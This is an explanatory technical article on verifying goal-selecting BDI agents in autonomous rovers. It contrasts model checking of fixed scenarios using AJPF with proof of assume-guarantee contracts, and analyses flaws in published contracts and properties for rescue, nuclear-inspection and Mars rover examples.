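# Checking a goal-selecting agent in chosen scenarios and proving its contract in general

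## The agent, its contract and the two ways of checking it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when to do it. Autonomous robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft often have one component for the important decisions and leave steering and movement to conventional control software. In some of them, the deciding component is a goal-selecting agent, which picks the machine's next destination or task while other software works out how to get there or do it. The designers can write down what the agent must do as a contract, a condition that its outputs must meet for every input they permit. Verification checks whether the agent meets the contract, using methods that range from running tests to mathematical proof. Engineers often check the agent only in a few situations they wrote by hand, though, and success in those situations doesn't show that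 the contract holds for every permitted input.

### A rover that has to choose

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2022), Dennis describes a rover that searches a disaster area. A vision sensor helps it navigate, and an infrared sensor detects heat that might come from an injured or trapped person. The rover's goal-selecting agent, which Dennis calls the goal reasoning agent, sets one target location at a time, either a hot spot to search or the charger's position.

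A route planner then proposes obstacle-free routes to the target. A second agent, the plan execution agent, selects a route based partly on the battery level and has the rover follow it. It can also tell the goal-selecting agent that the rover must recharge. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar inspection rover, which moves on a grid map of known size. Its goal-selecting agent chooses the hottest location unless the rover must recharge, its planner computes the routes, and another agent selects the shortest one.

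The goal-selecting agent chooses where to go, and the planner works out the route. *GRAVITAS*, a framework that applies model checking to both jobs, also treats them as separate problems. The two jobs have different standards of correctness. For the route planner, Dennis reports a proof that every route it suggests includes the current target as a waypoint. A planner with that property will still lead the rover to a cold, empty corner if given one as its target.

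Dennis's two agents are BDI agents, programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in an earlier article also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe beliefs as the information the program holds about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer supplies rules of the form "if this is the goal and these are the beliefs, then do that". An engineer can inspect the program to find the rule and beliefs that led to a choice. A neural network can also act autonomously, but the reasons for its actions are often opaque.

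The beliefs come largely from percepts, which are yes-or-no facts that the environment reports to the agent. As Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out, an agent of this kind rarely works from exact sensor values. Other software watches the sensor and reports only whether the value has reached a threshold. The agent can therefore distinguish only a small number of situations, and the whole approach to checking it depends on that. Heat readings fit this scheme less well. "There is a source of heat 7 in this cell" is still either true or false, but there is a separate percept for every cell and every level of heat.

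Because the agent acts on its beliefs, verification checks its choices rather than their results in the world. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the example of a rescue robot whose sensors miss a survivor under rubble. They consider the robot's decision-making correct if it made the best choice it could with the information it had. Judging whether the sensors are good enough requires separate evidence.

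### The contract

A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, write the general form as

$$\forall\, \bar{i}, \bar{o} \cdot \mathcal{A}(\bar{i}) \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \mathcal{G}(\bar{o})$$

This form of the contract omits a piece of notation that marks the component's execution. For all inputs $\bar{i}$ and outputs $\bar{o}$, if the assumption $\mathcal{A}$ holds of the inputs, then eventually the guarantee $\mathcal{G}$ will hold of the outputs. The diamond, $\Diamond$, means "eventually" in temporal logic, which is used to reason about how things change over time. The box, $\Box$, means "always". For example, $\Box(\textit{obstacle} \Rightarrow \Diamond\, \textit{stop})$ means that at every moment, if there is an obstacle, the machine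 stops then or later. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that took an hour to pick its target would satisfy a contract of this form. Any requirement on speed has to be specified separately.

Trélat (2025), in the seminar slides *Compositional Verification*, sets out the contract of the rover's goal-selecting agent in four parts. The inputs come from the vision sensor, the heat sensor and the plan execution agent. The agent updates a single variable, the target goal $g$. The assumption is $\top$, the logical symbol for "true". The guarantee is

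$$\big(g \neq \textit{chargePos} \Rightarrow \exists h \in \mathbb{N} \cdot (g,h) \in \textit{GoalSet} \wedge \forall p, h_1 \cdot (p,h_1) \in \textit{GoalSet} \Rightarrow h \geq h_1\big)$$
$$\wedge\; \big(\textit{recharge} \Leftrightarrow g = \textit{chargePos}\big)$$

The formula appears in Dennis (2022). Dennis and Fisher's textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the same search-and-rescue example, and its index lists the assume-guarantee contracts for it on pages 197 to 200.

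*GoalSet* is a set of pairs, each containing a position and its heat. The first line applies only when the target is not the charging position ($g \neq \textit{chargePos}$). In that case, the pair $(g,h)$ must be in the set for some natural number $h$, so the agent must choose its target from the positions in the set. For every pair $(p,h_1)$ in the set, $h$ must also be at least as large as $h_1$, so no candidate is hotter than the chosen one. If two positions tie for hottest, the agent may choose either. Dennis's English paraphrase describes the heat of all other positions as "lower", which would rule out a tie, but the formula allows it.

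The second line has a double arrow, "if and only if". The target must be the charging position whenever the rover needs to recharge, and must be something else whenever it does not. Dennis's paraphrase gives only the first half, and the other half turns out to matter a good deal. Take an agent that sends the rover to the charger and leaves it there for good. It never has a target other than the charging position, so the first line holds trivially, and it is certainly at the charger whenever it needs to be. Only the second direction of the double arrow excludes it. (The formula has flaws of its own: with an empty goal set and no need to recharge, no choice of $g$ satisfies it.)

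Dennis also gives a rule for when any component obeys its contract. If the component receives an input while its assumption holds, then it eventually emits an output, and at that point its guarantee holds and anything that was true of the variables it does not update is still true. Without this last condition, a component could meet the guarantee above by deleting the hotter entries from the goal set. Since the goal-selecting agent updates only $g$, the heat values and the recharge flag must be the same when it emits its output as when it received its input.

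An assumption normally narrows a component's responsibility. In *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019), for example, an agent that picks the shortest route may assume that every route it receives contains the goal location. If the planner breaks that condition, the agent is not responsible for the result. The rover's goal-selecting agent has the assumption "true", which excludes nothing, so it has to give a right answer for every goal set and either value of the recharge flag.

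### Model checking and theorem proving

In Cardoso and colleagues' account of the two main formal techniques, model checkers exhaustively explore the search space and theorem provers use mathematical proof.

A model checker follows every possible execution of a system and checks each against a logical property. If an execution violates the property, the tool returns that execution as a counterexample. Dennis illustrates this with an agent that has two rules, "if you believe there is an obstacle then stop" and "if you believe there is a path then follow it". The property to check is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The agent may perceive an obstacle, a path, both, or neither. If the programmer has given the second rule priority over the first, the agent violates the property only when it perceives both, because it then follows the path into the obstacle.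 Dennis reports that mistakes of this kind, where the program mishandles events that occur together, are typical of what model checking finds.

The agent cannot run by itself, however. During a check, its percepts come from the test environment, a program that stands in for the sensors, the other components and the world. In the example, this program can produce all four combinations, so the model checker's result holds for every possible input. If its author had included only the first three, the model checker would have explored all three and reported success without checking the fourth.

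A theorem prover derives the property from a description of the component by logical steps. The user states what must be true before and after the component runs, and the tool generates the statements that need proof and proves many of them automatically. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues describe two such tools, Dafny for programs and Event-B for models of systems. For the rover's agent, the proof would treat the heats $h$ and $h_1$ as variables rather than run through particular values, so the number of values would not matter. However, someone has to find the argument, and often has to write a mathematical model of the component first. Cardoso and colleagues note that formal verification is usually feasible only on an abstraction of a system, while testing can exercise the code that will actually run.

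### From a few scenarios to every input

For the rover, Dennis used AJPF, a model checker that runs on the code of a BDI agent, to prove two results. If the agent believed that a recharge was required, it set the charging position as its goal. If no recharge was required, it selected the position with the highest heat signature. Dennis notes that the proof was "for specific assumed positions", which she had embedded in the test environment, and did not cover the general properties in the contract. Trélat's slides omit this caveat and describe the step as a check with AJPF that each agent meets its contract, so a reader of the slides alone would take the contract as established.

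The difference is easy to state in logic. Let $s$ stand for one complete input, meaning a goal set together with a recharge flag, and let $\textit{OK}(s)$ mean that the agent, given $s$, eventually outputs a goal that satisfies the guarantee. A check in $k$ chosen scenarios, here with one input each, establishes

$$\textit{OK}(s_1) \wedge \textit{OK}(s_2) \wedge \dots \wedge \textit{OK}(s_k)$$

while the contract is

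$$\forall s \cdot \mathcal{A}(s) \Rightarrow \textit{OK}(s).$$

If the scenarios satisfy the assumption, the second formula implies the first. The converse holds only if $s_1$ to $s_k$ are all the inputs that satisfy the assumption, or some further argument shows that the agent must treat every other input like one of these. The scenario check proves a contract whose assumption is "the input is one of $s_1, \dots, s_k$", whereas the assumption in the published contract is "true".

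Suppose a faulty agent adopts the first hot spot it is told about and ignores all later ones. The scenario has a source of heat 8 in one cell and a source of heat 5 in another, and the test environment always reports the hotter one first. The agent picks the hotter cell and the check passes. Model checking adds nothing here because every execution the tool can reach begins with the same report. If the environment may send the two reports in either order, the tool, checking the same property, tries both orders and finds the execution in which the agent picks the cooler cell.

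Model checking is exhaustive only within the environment it is given, so it does not always establish more than testing does. Testing the obstacle-and-path agent in all four cases would establish its property as firmly as a model checker could, provided the agent always behaves the same way when it receives the same percepts. A formal check of the rover's agent on one fixed map leaves almost all of its contract unproven.

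Checking chosen scenarios leaves almost all inputs unchecked. A small map of four by four cells, each with one of 10 heat levels, can take $10^{16}$ forms, and a recharge flag that is either on or off doubles that to $2 \times 10^{16}$ inputs. Ten scenarios cover one input in $2 \times 10^{15}$. A computer that checked a million inputs per second would need more than 600 years for the rest. The contract itself permits infinitely many inputs, because its heat values are natural numbers without an upper limit. These figures also count only single inputs. A rover receives inputs one after another, and if the agent's memory of the last one can affect what it does with the next, there are already $4 \times 10^{32}$ pairs for the small map.

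These figures do not measure the risk that the agent is wrong. An agent that compares heat values correctly handles nearly all of those maps in the same way, and a few well-chosen scenarios may well expose the mistakes a programmer is likely to make. But proving that the agent handles the maps in the same way requires examining how its program stores and compares the candidates.

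## Checking the agent's program in a fixed scenario

AJPF, the model checker that Dennis used for the rescue rover, runs the agent's own program in a test environment. The most detailed published check of this kind concerns a simulated rover in a nuclear waste store. It replaced a guarantee about every waypoint on any map with separate properties about one list of 12 waypoints.

### How AJPF explores a program

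Dennis describes AJPF as a version of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. Programmers write BDI agents in special-purpose languages such as GWENDOLEN, but the interpreters for these languages are Java programs. AJPF runs the interpreter and the interpreter runs the agent, so the check applies to the agent's actual code. With many other model checkers, an engineer must first write a simplified model of the program, which may leave out an important mistake. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, count it as a benefit that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation. The check happens before operation, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

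In each cycle, a GWENDOLEN agent takes in percepts, updates its beliefs, picks a plan whose conditions hold and carries out the next step of that plan. The state of the whole system consists of the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions together with the state of the test environment. AJPF runs the agent from the initial state. When more than one thing can happen next, for instance because the test environment picks at random whether to report an obstacle, AJPF follows one option and comes back later for the others.

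It also stores each state it reaches. If it reaches a stored state again, it stops following that path, because it has already explored, or will explore, everything that can follow. It then returns to the most recent choice with an untried option and continues from there. The search ends when no untried options remain.

During the search, AJPF tests a property written in temporal logic, with extra operators for the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and past actions. A single state is enough to violate some properties, such as the requirement that the agent never believe two contradictory things. Properties of the form $\Box(P \Rightarrow \Diamond Q)$ are harder to check because a counterexample is a whole execution, in which $P$ holds at some point and $Q$ does not hold then or later. If the number of states is finite and such an execution exists, then there is one that either stops or ends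 in an endless loop, so the model checker looks for an execution of this kind.

This gives a model checker one advantage over a test run even if the scenario allows only one sequence of events. Someone who has watched a robot for an hour without seeing $Q$ can't tell whether $Q$ would have occurred in the next minute. A model checker can settle this by finding a loop in which $Q$ never occurs.

The search needs a finite number of states. If an agent has a belief that counts its own cycles, no two of its states are the same, so AJPF would never return to a stored state and would run until it exhausted the computer's memory. A test environment that may report any natural number as a heat level causes the same problem at the first report, because it has infinitely many possible values. Engineers therefore fix a finite set of inputs in advance, often with a single map.

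Properties for AJPF can't contain variables either. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, note that every property must be ground, meaning that its author has filled in every name and number. The model checker treats "the agent believes it is going to waypoint 4" as a single indivisible statement that is true or false in each state, unrelated to the same statement about waypoint 5. An engineer can't write "for every $i$, after waypoint $i$ the agent goes to waypoint $i+1$", because this needs the same $i$ in both halves. The language accepts an underscore where any value will do, but an underscore can't carry a value from one half of a property to the other.

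### A rover in a nuclear waste store

In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) used a simulation of a Jackal, a small wheeled rover, inspecting a nuclear waste store. They added a GWENDOLEN agent to an existing simulation to make the high-level decisions, while standard path-planning software handles the driving. The rover has to take a radiation reading at each of 12 waypoints. Waypoint 0 is the door, which is the entrance, exit and decontamination zone. The simulation has no battery, so radiation is the only reason in the requirements for abandoning the mission. The sensor software labels a reading green if it is below 120, orange if it is at least 120 but below 250, and red if it is 250 or above.

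The agent's contract assumes only that the radiation status is one of the three colours. In plain words, it has three guarantees:

1. If the rover is at a waypoint and has inspected it, and the radiation is green, the agent sends the rover to the next waypoint, or to the exit if there is no next waypoint.
2. If the rover is at a waypoint that it has not inspected, the agent has it carry out the inspection.
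3. If the radiation is orange or red, or no waypoints remain, the agent sends the rover to the exit.

The number 12 doesn't appear anywhere in these guarantees. They cover any map that assigns numbers to positions.

The program begins with a list of fixed beliefs that give the coordinates of each location and the location that comes after it. Its first goal is to inspect location 1. Its main plans do the following:

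| Event | Condition | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adopts the goal of inspecting a location | It believes there is no danger and it is not heading for the exit | It records the location as its destination and sends the command to move there |
| A move succeeds | The destination has a successor on the list | It deletes the destination, inspects, records the inspection and adopts the goal of inspecting the successor |
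| A move succeeds | The destination is the exit | It prints "Decontamination" and does nothing more |
| A move fails | The agent has any destination | It prints "Failure" |
| The agent comes to believe that radiation is orange or red | It is not already heading for the exit | It records the exit as its destination and sends the command to move there |

The agent therefore either takes the next location on its list as its goal or leaves. On a mission without trouble, the first two plans alternate, one sending the rover off and the other handling its arrival.

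In the last plan, the agent adds the exit as a destination but does not delete the old one, which affects the properties. If it learns of danger on the way to waypoint 7, it believes from then on that it is going to both waypoint 7 and waypoint 0.

### One property for each waypoint

Without the branch for the last waypoint, the first guarantee reads

$$\forall x', y', i \cdot \big(\textit{at}(x',y') \wedge \textit{wayP}(x',y') = i \wedge \textit{inspected}(i) \wedge \textit{status} \notin \{\textit{red}, \textit{orange}\}\big)$$
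$$\Rightarrow \exists x, y \cdot \textit{wayP}(x,y) = i+1 \wedge \textit{command} = \textit{move}(x,y)$$

Here $\textit{wayP}$ gives the number of the waypoint at a pair of coordinates. AJPF can't check this formula directly because it contains variables and refers to coordinates, which are decimal numbers that the property language handles badly. Luckcuck and colleagues replaced coordinates with waypoint numbers and wrote a separate property for each number. They did this by hand and point out that no formal link connects the contract to the properties.

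For waypoint 4, the parts correspond as follows:

| Guarantee with $i = 4$ | Property |
|---|---|
| The rover is at the coordinates of waypoint 4 | The agent believes that it was going to waypoint 4 and that its move has succeeded |
| The rover has inspected waypoint 4 | No counterpart |
| The radiation is neither orange nor red | The agent does not believe that there is orange or red danger |
| No counterpart | The agent does not believe that it is going to waypoint 0 |
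| The agent sends the command to move to waypoint 5 | The agent eventually believes that it is going to waypoint 5 |

With $B$ for "the agent believes", the complete property is

$$\Box\big((B\,\textit{going}(4) \wedge B\,\textit{movebase\_result}(\_,3) \wedge \neg B\,\textit{danger\_red}$$
$$\wedge\; \neg B\,\textit{danger\_orange} \wedge \neg B\,\textit{going}(0)) \Rightarrow \Diamond B\,\textit{going}(5)\big)$$

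The path planner sends a result after each move, and the value 3 means success. The underscore stands for the move's identification number, which is irrelevant here. Luckcuck and colleagues made the property stricter by leaving out the condition that the rover has inspected the waypoint, so the property applies in more situations. The extra condition about waypoint 0 makes the property less strict, because it excludes the moments when the agent has already turned back but still holds the belief about its old destination.

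On a mission without danger, the program satisfies the property in two steps. When the move to waypoint 4 succeeds, the agent inspects that waypoint and adopts the goal of inspecting waypoint 5. The plan for that goal begins by adding the belief that the agent is going to waypoint 5, as the property's right-hand side requires.

The end of the list needs separate treatment. In the contract, "there is no next waypoint" means that no coordinates anywhere on the map have the number $i+1$. A ground property can't express a search through all coordinates. But in a scenario with a fixed list, everyone knows where the list ends, so Luckcuck and colleagues replaced the condition with "the agent is at waypoint 12":

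$$\Box\big((B\,\textit{going}(12) \wedge B\,\textit{movebase\_result}(\_,3)) \Rightarrow \Diamond B\,\textit{going}(0)\big)$$

This property has no conditions on radiation, because the rover should go to the exit from waypoint 12 whatever the reading.

The first guarantee thus becomes 12 properties for waypoints 0 to 11 and one for waypoint 12. The second becomes 24, two for each waypoint from 1 to 12. The first of each pair requires the agent to eventually carry out an inspection, and the second requires it to believe that it has done so. The command to inspect doesn't name a waypoint, so an inspection at waypoint 5 could satisfy the first property for waypoint 4 even if the agent missed the inspection there. The third guarantee becomes two properties, one for orange and one for red, each requiring the agent to eventually believe that it is going to waypoint 0. Its clause about having no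 waypoints left needs no separate property because the first guarantee's property for waypoint 12 covers it.

That makes 39 properties. One of them, the first guarantee's property for waypoint 0, can't fail because it applies only if the agent both believes and does not believe that it is going to waypoint 0. Luckcuck and colleagues call the property for waypoint 12 the "12th" of its group, so they may have meant to start at waypoint 1, which would give 38.

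### Did the scenario include danger?

The check is much less demanding if the test environment never reported radiation, because the rover then only has to work through its list. Luckcuck and colleagues say they checked the program "working with a specific scenario", but their article does not list the percepts in that scenario. In a separate experiment, they timed the rover in a 3D simulation with and without runtime monitors, which are programs that check a running system for violations. There the rover met dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and turned back to the door. That experiment doesn't show what the test environment reported, because AJPF needs a test environment written in Java and doesn't run the 3D simulation.

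The program and the properties are enough for a partial answer. Suppose the rover arrives at waypoint 4 and the agent has no belief about danger. Every condition on the left of the waypoint 4 property holds, so the property requires the agent to believe at some point that it is going to waypoint 5. The sensor software reports red only after the rover inspects waypoint 4. The agent then makes the exit its destination. Its plan for inspecting waypoint 5 no longer applies, because that plan requires that there is no danger and that the agent is not heading for the exit. The rover leaves without going to waypoint 5, which is the right decision under the third guarantee but makes the property false.

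If the test environment could have produced this sequence, AJPF would have returned it as a counterexample, but Luckcuck and colleagues report that the property passed. If the published plans are complete on this point, the scenario for the first guarantee can't have included a report of danger between the rover's arrival at waypoint 4 and its departure for waypoint 5. The same reasoning applies to waypoints 1 to 11. Danger could still have appeared while the rover was moving or at the instant it arrived, when the conditions on the left would not hold.

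The missing case is important, though. Under its contract, the sensor reports the radiation status in response to the command to inspect, which the agent gives after it arrives. The designers should therefore expect a report of danger between the agent's arrival at a contaminated waypoint and its departure.

Luckcuck and colleagues may have checked the two properties about orange and red in another scenario. If that scenario contained no danger, both properties passed without the agent ever having to turn back.

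### A patrol on Mars

Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues had earlier checked a similar agent in a simulation of Curiosity, NASA's Mars rover. The real rover gets most of its orders from a team on Earth, and messages take between 4 and 24 minutes to reach it. In the simulation, a GWENDOLEN agent makes the decisions instead. It starts at a point called *o* and repeatedly patrols waypoints A, B and C in that order. It should skip a waypoint with high radiation until the level drops, and keep the rover's arm and mast closed in high wind.

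Cardoso and colleagues give three examples of the properties they checked with AJPF, one for each waypoint. The property for waypoint C is

$$\Box\big(A\,\textit{move\_to\_waypoint}(C) \Rightarrow \Diamond B\,\textit{at}(C)\big)$$

where $A$ marks an action that the agent takes. Whenever the agent sends the rover to waypoint C, it eventually believes that the rover is there. The same formula with the other two names covers A and B.

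A patrol has no end, so a test can cover only a finite number of laps. AJPF can check every lap if the agent and the test environment eventually return to a state they have been in before, because nothing new can happen along that path afterwards.

The three properties depend on the test environment as much as on the agent. The agent believes it is at waypoint C because it receives a percept of arrival from the Java program that replaces Mars. A correct agent passes if that program always reports arrival, but the same agent would fail without making a bad decision if the program allowed the wheels to get stuck in the sand. The waypoint 4 property for the Jackal is better in this respect because it requires only that the agent choose waypoint 5, whether or not the rover gets there.

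None of the three properties covers the choice between waypoints, either. An agent that drove into high radiation at waypoint B would satisfy all of them as long as it arrived. Cardoso and colleagues dealt with radiation at B in a separate Dafny model of the agent.

### The agent that looks for heat

The rescue rover's agent has a harder decision than either of these because it must compare numbers. Dennis checked one property about recharging and one about choosing the hottest position. She says the code is among the examples distributed with MCAPL, the software framework that includes AJPF. Her article doesn't give the positions in the test environment or their heat levels.

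The recharging property is that if the agent believes a recharge is required, it eventually sets the charging position as its goal. This property fits AJPF well because it has no variables, so one ground property expresses all of it. The scenario limits only the circumstances in which AJPF checks it, such as which hot spots the agent knows about when the request to recharge arrives.

The property about the hottest position fits badly. To say that no position is hotter than the chosen one, the contract uses variables for the other positions and their heats, and AJPF does not allow them. Suppose the test environment reports heat 8 in cell (1,2) and heat 5 in cell (3,3). (The numbers and the names in the formula are made up for illustration.) A ground property for this scenario could be

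$$\Box\big((B\,\textit{heat}(1,2,8) \wedge B\,\textit{heat}(3,3,5) \wedge \neg B\,\textit{recharge}) \Rightarrow \Diamond B\,\textit{target}(1,2)\big)$$

The engineer who wrote this property worked out that 8 is more than 5 and put in the corresponding position, so the property doesn't mention "the hottest position". AJPF can then establish that the agent chooses the same position, but not that it does so by comparing heats. An agent that always picks the cell with the lowest first coordinate would also pass, but it would fail in a second scenario with the heats swapped.

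This weakness affects the Jackal's properties less. Their variable ranges over a list of 12 waypoints, so 12 properties cover every waypoint the Jackal can be at. The equivalent for the rescue rover would be a property for every possible set of hot spots, which is infeasible even on a small map.

### Other maps, longer lists and different sequences

When a property passes, it holds in every execution of the agent's real program that the test environment allows, including executions that never end and ones a tester would be unlikely to find. How far the result extends to other conditions depends on the program and on what changes.

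The Jackal's published plans only copy waypoint coordinates from a belief into a command and never compare them. If the operators of the store moved waypoint 4 by two metres and updated the list, the agent would still choose waypoint 5 after it. That is a good reason to extend the result to other layouts with the same 12 waypoint numbers, but it comes from reading the program, not from AJPF. The same argument doesn't apply to the rescue rover, because its choice depends on the numbers it receives.

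If someone added a 13th waypoint, all 39 properties could still pass. The property for waypoint 12 requires only that the rover eventually head for the exit, so a rover that visited waypoint 13 first would satisfy it. A rover that ignored waypoint 13 would also pass, because none of the properties covers that waypoint. To check the longer list, the engineers would have to write new properties and run AJPF again.

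Checking the program with one fixed list may be acceptable. A waste store's layout rarely changes, and if a rover will only work in one building with one list, a check with that list covers the only map the rover will use. Operators could repeat the check whenever they change the list. This wouldn't work for a rescue rover, because nobody knows where the survivors are until it gets there.

Even in a single store, the sequence of inputs can vary. If the Jackal took exactly one reading at each waypoint and every move succeeded, there would be 25 possible missions. In one, all readings are green, and in the other 24, the first dangerous reading comes at one of the 12 waypoints and is either orange or red. A test environment could easily produce them all. But radiation reports can also arrive while the rover is moving or between steps of a plan, and any move can fail, so the real number of sequences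 is much larger.

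## How the checked properties differ from the contract

Even on the missions that AJPF explored, the 39 properties don't mean the same as the Jackal agent's contract, because Luckcuck and colleagues changed more than the notation when they translated it. Some changes weakened the check. Others removed mistakes in the contract, so the agent passed properties derived from it even though no agent could meet the contract itself.

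The three guarantees are easier to follow with names. The next-waypoint guarantee sends the rover on after a safe inspection, the inspection guarantee has it inspect a waypoint it hasn't inspected yet, and the exit guarantee sends it to the door. In slightly shortened notation, the inspection guarantee is

$$\forall x', y', i \cdot \big(\textit{at}(x',y') \wedge \textit{wayP}(x',y') = i \wedge \neg\textit{inspected}(i)\big) \Rightarrow \textit{command} = \textit{inspect}(i)$$

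and the exit guarantee is

$$\forall i \cdot \big(\textit{status} \in \{\textit{red}, \textit{orange}\} \vee \neg\exists x, y \cdot \textit{wayP}(x,y) = i+1\big)$$
$$\Rightarrow \exists x'', y'' \cdot \textit{wayP}(x'',y'') = 0 \wedge \textit{command} = \textit{move}(x'',y'')$$

| | Contract | Properties for AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| When the rover must inspect | It is at waypoint $i$ and has not inspected it | Its move to waypoint $i$ has succeeded, and the agent believes neither that there is danger nor that it is heading for the exit |
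| What the agent must then do | Send the command to inspect waypoint $i$ | Carry out an inspection, now or later |
| When the rover must leave | Radiation is orange or red, or some number $i$ has no successor on the map | The agent believes that there is danger, or its move to waypoint 12 has succeeded |
| What the agent must then do | Send the command to move to waypoint 0 | Believe, now or later, that it is going to waypoint 0 |

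### An inspection without a number

Luckcuck and colleagues noticed that the program's "inspect" action carries no waypoint number, so a later inspection can satisfy the property for a waypoint that the agent did not inspect. An agent that drove to all 12 waypoints and inspected only the last would satisfy all 12 properties of this kind, because that inspection would come after every arrival.

Their remedy was the second group of properties, about the agent's belief that it has inspected the waypoint. The agent writes this belief itself, in the step of its plan that follows "inspect". An earlier version of the article printed the plan without that step. (The latest version prints the new properties with the belief "inspect", which the published plans never add. The surrounding text makes clear that "inspected", with the waypoint's number, is the belief they meant.)

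If a property about the belief passes, the agent reached the line after "inspect" in its plan for that waypoint. The belief identifies the waypoint by number, which the action alone does not, but a pass doesn't show that the sensor took a reading or that the rover was in the right place. If a programmer changed the plan so that the agent inspected only at waypoint 12 but still added the belief at every stop, the agent would pass all 24 properties, 12 about the action and 12 about the belief, after taking a single reading.

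The published plans may produce a false belief of this kind. Suppose the red reading from waypoint 7 reaches the agent just after it sets off for waypoint 8. The agent turns back but still believes it is going to waypoint 8. When it arrives at the door, the plan for an ordinary arrival applies, because the agent still has a destination with a successor on the list. If the interpreter tries the plans in their printed order, the agent inspects at the door and records waypoint 8 as inspected. None of the properties would fail, because those about inspection don't apply while the agent also believes it is going to the exit.

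A stricter property wouldn't need the belief at all. Temporal logic has an operator $U$, "until", and with $D$ for the agent's last action, the right-hand side for waypoint 4 could be

$$\neg B\,\textit{going}(5)\; U\; D\,\textit{inspect}$$

This requires the agent to inspect before it sets off for waypoint 5, so a later inspection no longer counts. Alternatively, the sensor software could report which waypoint it has measured. The contract already assumes this, since *inspected* is an input to the agent and an output in the sensor's contract.

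### Two commands at once

Luckcuck and colleagues report the missing number and their remedy for it. They do not report the defects below, which come from a reading of the contract as printed in the latest version of their article.

Take a rover at waypoint 4, which it has not inspected, while the radiation status is red. The contract's assumption permits this input, because it asks only that the status be one of the three colours. The inspection guarantee makes no exception for danger, so it requires

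$$\textit{command} = \textit{inspect}(4).$$

The exit guarantee makes no exception for waypoints that still need inspection, so for the coordinates $(x'',y'')$ of the door it requires

$$\textit{command} = \textit{move}(x'',y'').$$

The agent's only output, *command*, is either an inspection or a move. It can't be both, so no program gives a correct answer to this input.

The contract doesn't allow the agent to inspect first and leave afterwards. It requires the agent to eventually produce an output for which the guarantees hold, and Luckcuck and colleagues specify that each contract produces at most one output for each input. The agent's Dafny version, however, returns a list of commands, which can include both inspecting and leaving.

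Unless something has marked the door (waypoint 0) as inspected, this input can occur even though the sensor reports a colour only after an inspection. A red status at an uninspected waypoint would be left over from an earlier reading, and the rover should already be on its way out. Its way out ends at the door, so the same two guarantees would clash there at the end of every abandoned mission. One would require the rover to inspect the door, and the other would require it to move there.

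The translation removed the clash in two ways. First, the inspection properties apply only if the agent believes there is no danger, so only the exit property applies at a waypoint with red radiation. Second, each property has its own "eventually". The contract has the form $\Diamond(p \wedge q)$, which requires both parts to hold at the same moment. Together, the separate properties require only $\Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q$, which an agent can satisfy by doing one thing and then the other.

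### A permanent order to leave

The exit guarantee has a second defect. In its English version, the rover must leave if there are no more waypoints. In the formula, $i$ should be the number of the rover's current waypoint, but the formula doesn't require this, so the guarantee has to hold for every natural number $i$, wherever the rover is.

The map has waypoints 0 to 12. When $i = 12$, the left-hand side is true because no coordinates have the number 13, so the agent must send the rover to the exit. This argument uses neither the radiation status nor the rover's position, so it holds in every state, including at the start of the mission. The same argument works for any map with finitely many waypoints if $i$ is the highest waypoint number.

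The next-waypoint guarantee fixes $i$ with the conditions $\textit{at}(x',y')$ and $\textit{wayP}(x',y') = i$. The printed exit guarantee also begins with "for all $x'$, $y'$ and $i$", but it never uses $x'$ or $y'$, which suggests that someone left these conditions out. In the AJPF version, "there is no next waypoint" became "the agent's move to waypoint 12 has succeeded", which puts the rover back into the condition. (The runtime monitor derived from the contract leaves out the clause about missing waypoints altogether.)

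With 13 waypoints, the cases where the contract is impossible to meet are easy to count. If the rover is at exactly one waypoint, its correct command depends on the waypoint, whether that waypoint has been inspected, and the colour of the radiation status, which gives $13 \times 2 \times 3 = 78$ situations.

| Version of the contract | Situations with no correct command |
|---|---|
| As printed | 51 |
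| The exit guarantee uses the rover's own waypoint for $i$ | 27 |
| The same, and the inspection guarantee applies only if there is no danger | 1 |
| The exit guarantee uses the rover's own waypoint and applies only after its inspection | 0 |

As printed, the contract can be met only where leaving is right, which is at an inspected waypoint with orange or red radiation (26 situations) and at waypoint 12 after a green reading (one situation). If $i$ is taken to be the rover's own waypoint, conflicts remain in the 26 situations where there is danger at an uninspected waypoint, and in one more at waypoint 12 before its inspection. In that last situation, the rover must inspect because it hasn't done so and must also leave because no waypoint follows. The AJPF properties avoid this last conflict by using "eventually", since the agent can inspect waypoint 12 and then leave.

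The repairs in the last two rows of the table would make the rover behave differently. At an uninspected waypoint with a red status, the version with one remaining conflict has the rover leave at once. The version with none has it inspect first, which fits the English wording, "if the Robot inspects a waypoint and the radiation level is dangerous". The extra reading might be valuable to the operators, but taking it keeps the rover in dangerous radiation longer. Somebody responsible for the rover should choose between the two versions, because an agent can satisfy the AJPF properties whether it leaves first or inspects first.

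The main risk of translating a contract into scenarios by hand is that a successful check can make a faulty contract look sound. An engineer writing a property about waypoint 12 pictures a rover there and naturally writes what the contract should have required. The agent passes, but the mistake remains in the contract. Luckcuck and colleagues use their contracts only as a guide to verification, so the check wasn't meant to prove the formulas. But they also combine the same contracts to derive properties of the whole system, where the formulas themselves matter.

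### What happens at the door

The translation has the opposite problem at waypoint 0, where it lost a requirement. For $i = 0$, the next-waypoint guarantee requires a rover at the door to go to waypoint 1 if the door has been inspected and the status is green. The corresponding AJPF property, if there is one, can't fail because its conditions contradict each other, so either way nothing checks that the rover leaves for waypoint 1.

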